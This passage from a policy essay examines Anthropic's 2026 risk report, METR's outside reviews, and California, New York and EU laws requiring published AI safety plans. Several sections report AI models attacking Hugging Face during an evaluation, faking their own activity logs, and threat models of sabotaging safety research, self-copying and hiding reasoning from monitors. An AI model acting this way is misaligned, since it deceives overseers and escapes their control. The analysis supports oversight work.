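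Cotra accepts that full transparency isn't possible, because evaluators have limited time and developers want to protect trade secrets. In the OpenAI investigation, METR explained its methods but did not publish its code or its instructions to the models that analysed the records. Her proposal also does little to make a company look for failures in the first place, and lawyers can use published evidence as easily as scientists can. This legal risk matters less to OpenAI and Anthropic, since the FTC has already demanded their records, than to a developer that no investigator has yet approached.

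## Anthropic's risk report and the outside review of it

Anthropic has explained more fully than most developers why it thinks people will not lose control of its models. It published a 186-page risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed two of the main sections. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and its reputation depends on being careful. This gives it a stronger commercial reason than most companies have to look for failures, but it also has more to lose by admitting them.

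### What Anthropic claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July 2026. The strongest were Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall and that only Anthropic's staff used. Including Model 2 was useful because published tests don't always reflect how companies use their models internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI as saying that models inside the companies often run without key safeguards.

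Anthropic considers three dangers: misaligned models, the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend. The report covers only catastrophic harm and describes eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to it. For example, the model could do poor work on safety research, hide flaws in the code or training data of later models, copy itself to outside computers, or interfere with decisions in a major government.

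Anthropic then estimates the risk from three kinds of misalignment, based on how likely each kind is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the company would be to stop that harm.

- Anthropic has already seen some misaligned behaviour, but expects it to do little harm.
- A severe fault that affects nearly everything a model does could be much worse. Anthropic thinks such a fault is very unlikely, but is only "somewhat" confident that it could prevent a catastrophe if one existed.
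- A severe fault might appear only in certain situations. Anthropic judges the expected harm to be low and thinks it would probably stop it.

The evidence that no severe, general fault exists is mostly indirect. Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no such fault. When Anthropic deliberately trained models to be badly misaligned, their behaviour was easy to spot, although the company trusts this evidence less since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also thinks a serious fault would probably have shown up during training or in its tests.

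All this depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving without getting caught. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is badly misaligned, and Anthropic's checks find nothing. If the checks would catch such a model 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.5%, but if the model can evade most of them and would be caught only 20% of the time, it falls only to about 4%. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may hide misbehaviour better, and recognise tests more often, than it believes.

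Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, while noting that the evidence could still support the old rating. It also disclosed several of its own mistakes. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing alarming things that it didn't have to. Agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Training had also put pressure on what models wrote in their private reasoning, which can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts and so make monitoring less reliable.

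### Who writes and approves the report

Anthropic's own staff write its risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), lists four main authors and two internal reviewers. One reviewer, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals people intend. The reviewers therefore knew the subject well, but they worked for the company whose models they were judging.

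Under the safety policy that applied in 2025, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and then informed the board. The officer at the time was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he was responsible both for improving the models and for judging whether they were safe to release. An internal auditor of the kind Schuett recommends would not have had that conflict.

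The August report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Claude can find gaps in an argument, but its approval is weak evidence here, since a misaligned model would have a reason to approve a reassuring assessment.

### METR's review

On 20 October 2026, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied solely on the internal version of the report, which contains material that Anthropic left out of the public one, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept all its conclusions.

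METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. METR's main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and it gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is worrying because Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Readers can learn very little from a company's verdict if the company would reach the same one whether the risk was low or high.

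The internal version included examples, withheld from the public, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This matters because Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to misbehave several times to cause a catastrophe, and that the company would notice at least one attempt. If it had a 20% chance of noticing each of ten independent attempts, it would have an 89% chance of noticing at least one. With a 5% chance per attempt, that would fall to 40%, and it would fall further if the model kept using the same gap in the monitoring.

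As with the records of the break-ins, some secrecy is reasonable, partly because a future model might, during its training, read about the gaps. But the secrecy gives the public a more reassuring picture than the reviewers saw, and only the reviewers can tell how large the difference is.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed what Anthropic's February report said about automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report didn't show this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the public report in response.

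### Just under two

On 5 November METR published a second review of the August report, this time covering automated research. Anthropic's early warning threshold is progress at twice the rate before AI helped. In the public report, it described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

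METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July. The public wording accurately described Anthropic's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which was far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. A fixed threshold gives a company a reason to settle on an estimate just below it, even if nobody intends to mislead.

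METR had much better access for this work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

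METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason for safety as well as business, since faster rivals would leave everyone less time to address the risks, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning.

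### What each side gains, and how independent METR is

Anthropic gains credibility from the reviews. Investors, customers and officials have little reason to trust a company that calls itself safe, and more reason to trust a group that criticises the company and still agrees that the risk is low. Anthropic also gets free advice, and answering reviewers' questions can help it find faults. It found its fourth break-in while collecting records for METR, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR gets information that it couldn't get elsewhere, and some influence over how developers assess risk.

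As with OpenAI, METR takes no fee from Anthropic but accepts free use of its models and depends on its permission. The terms have varied. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 before the model's September release, it had ten working days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. Anthropic could edit the summary, which METR then approved for the system card.

In September Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. The arrangement announced on 15 October covers six METR staff, who work with company hardware and have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis, and did so five days before the critical review came out. This arrangement and the decision to let that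 review appear uncut are the company's most substantial answer to doubts about its evidence.

Amodei compared the plan to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison fails because a bank can't send its supervisors home, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company to be a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

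METR's published reviews seem independent of Anthropic. METR said that the evidence was inadequate and that the monitoring looked worse from the inside. But it has so far always agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, so nobody knows what would happen if it called the risk high just before a major launch. Anthropic would have the most to gain from ending the arrangement in that situation.

A stricter contract also wouldn't solve the problem of expertise. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of evaluation as well as the evaluators' independence. Few people can judge an argument about hidden misalignment, and most of them know one another. A reviewer with fewer ties to Anthropic might have missed the weaknesses that METR found.

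### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy committed it to stop training or releasing stronger models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Version 3 of the policy, adopted that month, dropped the commitment to do this alone. Anthropic instead promised regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety, both of which it can revise. Some people had relied on the old commitment when making important decisions, such as whether to work at Anthropic.

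Kaplan told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop while its competitors raced ahead. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Their argument assumes that Anthropic is safer than the companies that would replace it. Suppose its business carries a 1% risk of disaster a year and would carry a 1.5% risk at a rival. A pause then reduces the total risk only if less than two-thirds of the business moves to rivals. If Anthropic were no safer than its rivals, a pause would reduce the risk unless all of the business moved. METR's review gives limited support to the idea that Anthropic is safer, because METR attributed the low risk mainly to what the models couldn't yet do.

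The change may have made it easier for Anthropic to be honest. It weakened the incentive Schuett described for staff to judge the safeguards adequate, and Anthropic could raise its risk rating from "very low" to "low" with little harm to itself. But for the same reason, such a finding may lead to few changes.

### Customers, shareholders and the race

Anthropic sells largely to businesses, which have the strongest commercial reasons to want a careful supplier. Its reputation also helps it recruit. Amodei says the company has made costly choices for safety. The examples reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) include strict filters against biological weapons, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for California's law on frontier AI. Amodei concedes that one could suggest ulterior motives for each. Mowshowitz accepts that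 the choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

The planned share offering gives Anthropic a new reason to warn investors about catastrophic risks. American law lets buyers of newly issued shares sue if the offering documents were materially false or misleading, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's prospectus does warn of catastrophic risks, as Sellers reported. But a company can write that its models might cause serious harm without running any new tests, and such a broad warning protects it in court better than a confident statement that they won't.

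The same law could make Anthropic more careful about what it claims in its risk reports. If it told the public that its monitoring was strong while its internal examples suggested otherwise, investors could use the difference against it, as the states used Meta's research against Meta. That might lead Anthropic to test its monitoring better, or to describe it more vaguely.

Once the shares trade, delaying a model will affect the quarterly results and probably the share price. Anthropic has some protection against this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its social mission against profit. It also set up a trust to choose a majority of the board, and the trust's members own no shares in the company. Neither arrangement has yet been tested by a large group of public shareholders who have lost money because of a safety delay.

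Anthropic also believes that being ahead contributes to safety. Amodei calls the company's strategy a "race to the top". It hopes to raise standards across the industry by building strong models responsibly, and he argues that this works much better if the company is at the frontier. This theory gives Anthropic a safety reason to do what its investors want anyway, and it could probably be used to justify almost any commercial decision to speed up.

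### "Not a safe AI company"

In October, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns on AI safety, published a list of complaints about Anthropic, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The complaints included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the new safety policy. Calvin also cited a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed that summer's break-ins on misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, a claim it later withdrew.

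Amodei replied that the computing deals and the research spending were ordinary business that predated the recent calls for a slowdown. He admitted that the company could have handled the letter and some other matters better, but said he was proud of its overall record.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision on pausing. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Some signers were safety researchers and others accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so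 they can't all have wanted the same remedy. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The main charge is fair as a description. METR's estimate supports the claim that Anthropic is accelerating, and Amodei has said that AI helping to build its successors is a reason to slow down. His best answer is still the "race to the top". He has also proposed laws that would slow every frontier developer, including Anthropic. The critics can reply that this only makes a slowdown depend on someone else.

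Tegmark's own institute ranked Anthropic first in its July safety index. This is consistent with the statement, because Anthropic can be the most careful of the leading developers and still not be careful enough, which is roughly Mowshowitz's view. Only the ranking matters to customers choosing a supplier, so a company can keep its commercial reputation for safety by staying slightly ahead of its rivals.

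### Staff who leave

Employees know more about a company's safety work than its customers do, and a frontier developer can't easily replace its best researchers. They can threaten to leave, or leave and explain why. On 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. He argued that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The post went viral, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days.

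Anthropic did not dismiss the concern. Hubinger personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged the current models low-risk. Within a week of the resignation, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and promised to embed outside evaluators. He may have planned this earlier, since in July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the American government to support ways of pacing AI development. Still, it is hard to find a customer complaint that got such a large response so quickly.

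David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is especially important because outsiders depend heavily on the reports his team wrote. However, his criticism of the culture doesn't show that any particular report was false.

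On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged employees who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. If many left together, they could slow a company down and warn the public. But each person can carry out a threat to resign only once, and the company then has one fewer employee who would object to a rushed launch. Those who stay may be more comfortable with the risks, so less critical people could write the next risk report.

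An employee who expects a share offering within months also has a strong financial reason to stay and avoid a public quarrel. Once the shares trade freely, employees give up less money by leaving, and Anthropic may find it harder to keep people who disagree with it.

Over time, employees may lose some of this influence to the models. Anthropic writes in its risk report that it has strong incentives to replace the skills and judgement of its technical staff with its models as far as possible, because such staff are scarce. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's figure that Claude already leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks. As that share rises, Anthropic will lose less when a researcher resigns.

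## Laws that make AI developers publish and follow their safety plans

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, less than two months after California began requiring large AI developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The law, SB 53, lets a company change its plan as long as it publishes the new version and a reason for the change. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to test them. Drug makers need approval before they start selling a drug, but none of these laws requires AI developers to get approval before they start selling a model.

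### Trust but verify

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at such a law, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and an emergency off switch for the most powerful models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight Californian members of Congress had called the dangers it addressed "hypothetical", according to Mission Local. Newsom then convened a group of researchers to write a report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

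*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting such laws into practice, argues that governments risk locking in bad rules if they regulate AI early and acting too late if they wait. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Companies know the most about the technology, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and officials check whether that evidence is sound.

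### What a developer must publish

SB 53 applies to models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure danger. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, that model may fall below the threshold.

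The law requires large developers to publish a safety plan, which it calls a framework. The framework must describe which abilities the company would treat as dangerous, what precautions it would then take, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the theft of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The law lets the developer choose the thresholds, precautions and tests. A company could probably write that it rarely uses outside assessors and still comply.

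When a large developer releases a new model or substantially changes an old one, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outsiders were involved. The developer can publish this summary in a system card. Brookings, a think tank, notes that much of the law requires what the major companies already claimed to do. But a company that breaks its own plan, or publishes its results weeks after the launch, now also breaks the law.

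Catastrophic risk means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. This definition leaves out most of the harms alleged in the lawsuits against OpenAI, because a chatbot that worsens the mental health of thousands of people does so in thousands of separate conversations, not in a single incident.

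### Incidents, whistleblowers and false statements

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury that follows the theft of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

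The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. CalMatters (2025) reports that legislators and the governor may see them, though perhaps without the parts that companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the office must also write a yearly summary that names no companies. Large developers must send the office summaries of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are also confidential.

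SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors every quarter what was reported.

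However, only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents get this protection. An engineer in another role who notices a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed who qualifies, and an analysis by the California Assembly confirms that legislators removed contractors. The new protection also doesn't cover employees who warn the public directly, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic.

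Finally, a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer says its test environments are secure. The statement is illegal if the developer has searched its logs and found break-ins. If it has never searched them, the statement may be excused, unless a court decides that making it without checking was unreasonable.

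### The first year

The first public accusation that a developer had violated California's new AI safety law came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not applied them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that.

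The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty appears to have followed. Writing its own rule gave OpenAI an advantage, because it could explain what the rule meant after the model had triggered it. A vaguer rule would have made this even easier.

The attack on Hugging Face that July was a more serious test of the reporting requirement. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the legal definition to the attack. It had injured nobody, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. The models had arguably deceived OpenAI, during an evaluation designed to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. But the category also requires a materially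 higher risk of catastrophe, and it would be harder to show that the attack demonstrated one. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the details of an incident to judge this risk, but the developer has to report those details only if the condition is already met.

Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR published its investigation and reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding strengthens the case that the models deceived OpenAI, but it doesn't settle the question about catastrophe. Even if the incident had been reportable, the state would have learned little, because the law requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description.

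California also has no routine way to find out whether developers obey the law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That has largely happened. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He doesn't appear to have sued any developer under SB 53 yet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the relevant Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

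Most visibly, the leading developers now usually publish their system cards on time. There is much less evidence that officials have checked their contents. Singer and colleagues still call SB 53 a critical first step, but they want California to build its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. Companies and governments compete for the few people who can do this work. Since contributing to the Carnegie report, one writer has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

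### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee them. A repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. But Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois both copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable in any of the three states. They also complain that some state laws, including Illinois's, stop agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models.

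CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as a sign that a consensus is forming around published safety plans. Such a consensus would spare developers conflicting rules, but other states would also copy any gaps in the California model.

### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The strictest cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including attacks by testers. It must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer that runs no tests on such a model therefore breaks European law, even if everything it publishes is true.

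A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send a framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed such an assessment, or they search properly and find nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a lot while good evaluators are scarce. Even when neither exception applies, the developer chooses the evaluator. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply.

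The code gives companies two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit this list of reportable events much better than California's. It is less clear how the European rules apply to an unreleased model that an American company is still testing.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. It can demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. It doesn't appear to have fined a developer under these rules yet. These powers let European officials check far more than Californian officials can, but most of what companies send to the AI Office stays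 confidential, so the public has to trust the officials to check it.

### Three minutes or eleven days

The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California Assembly. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so the maximum fine equals less than three minutes of its revenue. For OpenAI, whose revenue that year was reportedly about $13 billion, it equals about 40 minutes. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the full duties, it equals about 17.5 hours. The attorney general could allege many violations at once, but the maximum fines for 100 violations would equal little more than four hours of Meta's revenue.

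The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover (about 11 days' worth), whichever is higher. Based on 2025 turnover, the maximum fine would be about $6 billion for Meta and $390 million for OpenAI.

In the invented example from the start, testing left the company $19 million worse off on average. If the company had promised the test in its framework, skipped it and paid California's maximum fine, it would still be $18 million better off than if it had run the test. If it instead risked a European fine of $390 million, the test would be worth running once the chance of that fine was above about 5%. Besides any fine, a ruling that a company had broken its own safety plan would help people who sue it and worry its business customers, which may explain why OpenAI defended its compliance so firmly when so little money was at stake.

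### Writing less and looking less

A law that binds companies to their written safety plans gives them a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one company's plan promises outside testers at least 20 working days before each release, while another's promises to seek "appropriate external input". A single rushed launch would break the first promise, but hardly anything would break the second, so the first company takes on more legal risk by being specific.

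Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known safety policy, which then contained the commitment to pause, as a voluntary document. This arrangement lets a company set high goals without risking a fine whenever it falls short. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should also limit what a company can claim in a voluntary policy. But a state trying to hold Anthropic to the pause would have had a weaker case than if the commitment had been in the compliance framework.

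The requirement to publish and justify changes makes it harder for a company to weaken its safety plan quietly. If the company deletes a precise promise, it has to do so in public, where journalists and its own staff can ask why. But the requirement gives companies no reason to make precise promises.

Disclosure laws can also discourage companies from looking for problems, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts. SB 53 requires summaries of "any" assessment of the risks from internal use, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to send, and it is mainly the company's own framework that obliges it to do them. The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the company discovers it. If the law had covered the break-ins that Anthropic found in its old test records, Anthropic would have had to file several reports with the state because it searched, while a developer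 that never searched would have had nothing to report.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't report less by doing poor ones. They also suggest that companies report at regular intervals instead of right before a launch, when they have the strongest reason to rush. Companies could also combine and anonymise their findings, so that those that look hardest for risks don't suffer for it. The EU has partly adopted the first suggestion by requiring evaluations, but developers still largely design them, so the AI Office will have to judge whether they were thorough enough.

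### California tries again

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The next month, Governor Newsom signed a law on certifying independent verification organisations and regulating AI auditors, according to his *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026).

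On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that revive much of what he vetoed in 2024. They include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its successors. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly.

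Legislators introduced the first bills on 7 December. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and would make incidents like that summer's reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). It would also let a state agency shut down a model in an emergency. The more drastic SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research, set minimum spending on safety, and make developers wait before using a new model for research. In *RTFB* (2026), Mowshowitz endorses both bills but expects some very good objections to the main provisions of SB 27. Neither bill can advance before the legislature returns in January.

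AB 1 would make far more incidents reportable. This would give companies a stronger incentive not to look for incidents, unless the state also required them to search their records.

### Federal proposals and the charge of capture

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law for frontier developers in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like premarket approval, the wait would delay careful companies as well as careless ones.

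A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

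David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. The worry is reasonable because large developers can afford rules that would hurt a smaller rival. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and about 0.01% for Meta. Exempting smaller companies reduces this problem. Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, which is closer to what safety advocates feared from the leaked bill. An industry's support for a law is therefore poor evidence for or against it, and legislators have to look at who would bear the costs and who would choose the tests.

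CSIS reports that the federal government has resisted state AI laws because it fears that overregulation will slow AI development. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A required test may be out of date within a year, and companies could then spend their time passing it instead of looking for newer dangers. This risk is a stronger reason to let a regulator update the tests than to require none.

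The claim that the dangers are hypothetical is harder to defend now than it was in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But an early law might have required the wrong tests, and nobody can know whether its auditors would have noticed the warning signs that OpenAI's own managers missed. Ro Khanna, a Californian congressman who opposed SB 1047, told the same outlet that he didn't regret opposing it. He wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blames for the attack.

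None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, the bill on licensed verifiers, has been before the House since July. AI Frontiers describes it as the successor to a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would override state and local laws on the development of AI models for three years, and that nobody had formally introduced it. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when a new one begins on 3 January. If the new Congress passed the draft as written, the law could block some of the testing requirements California is now considering.
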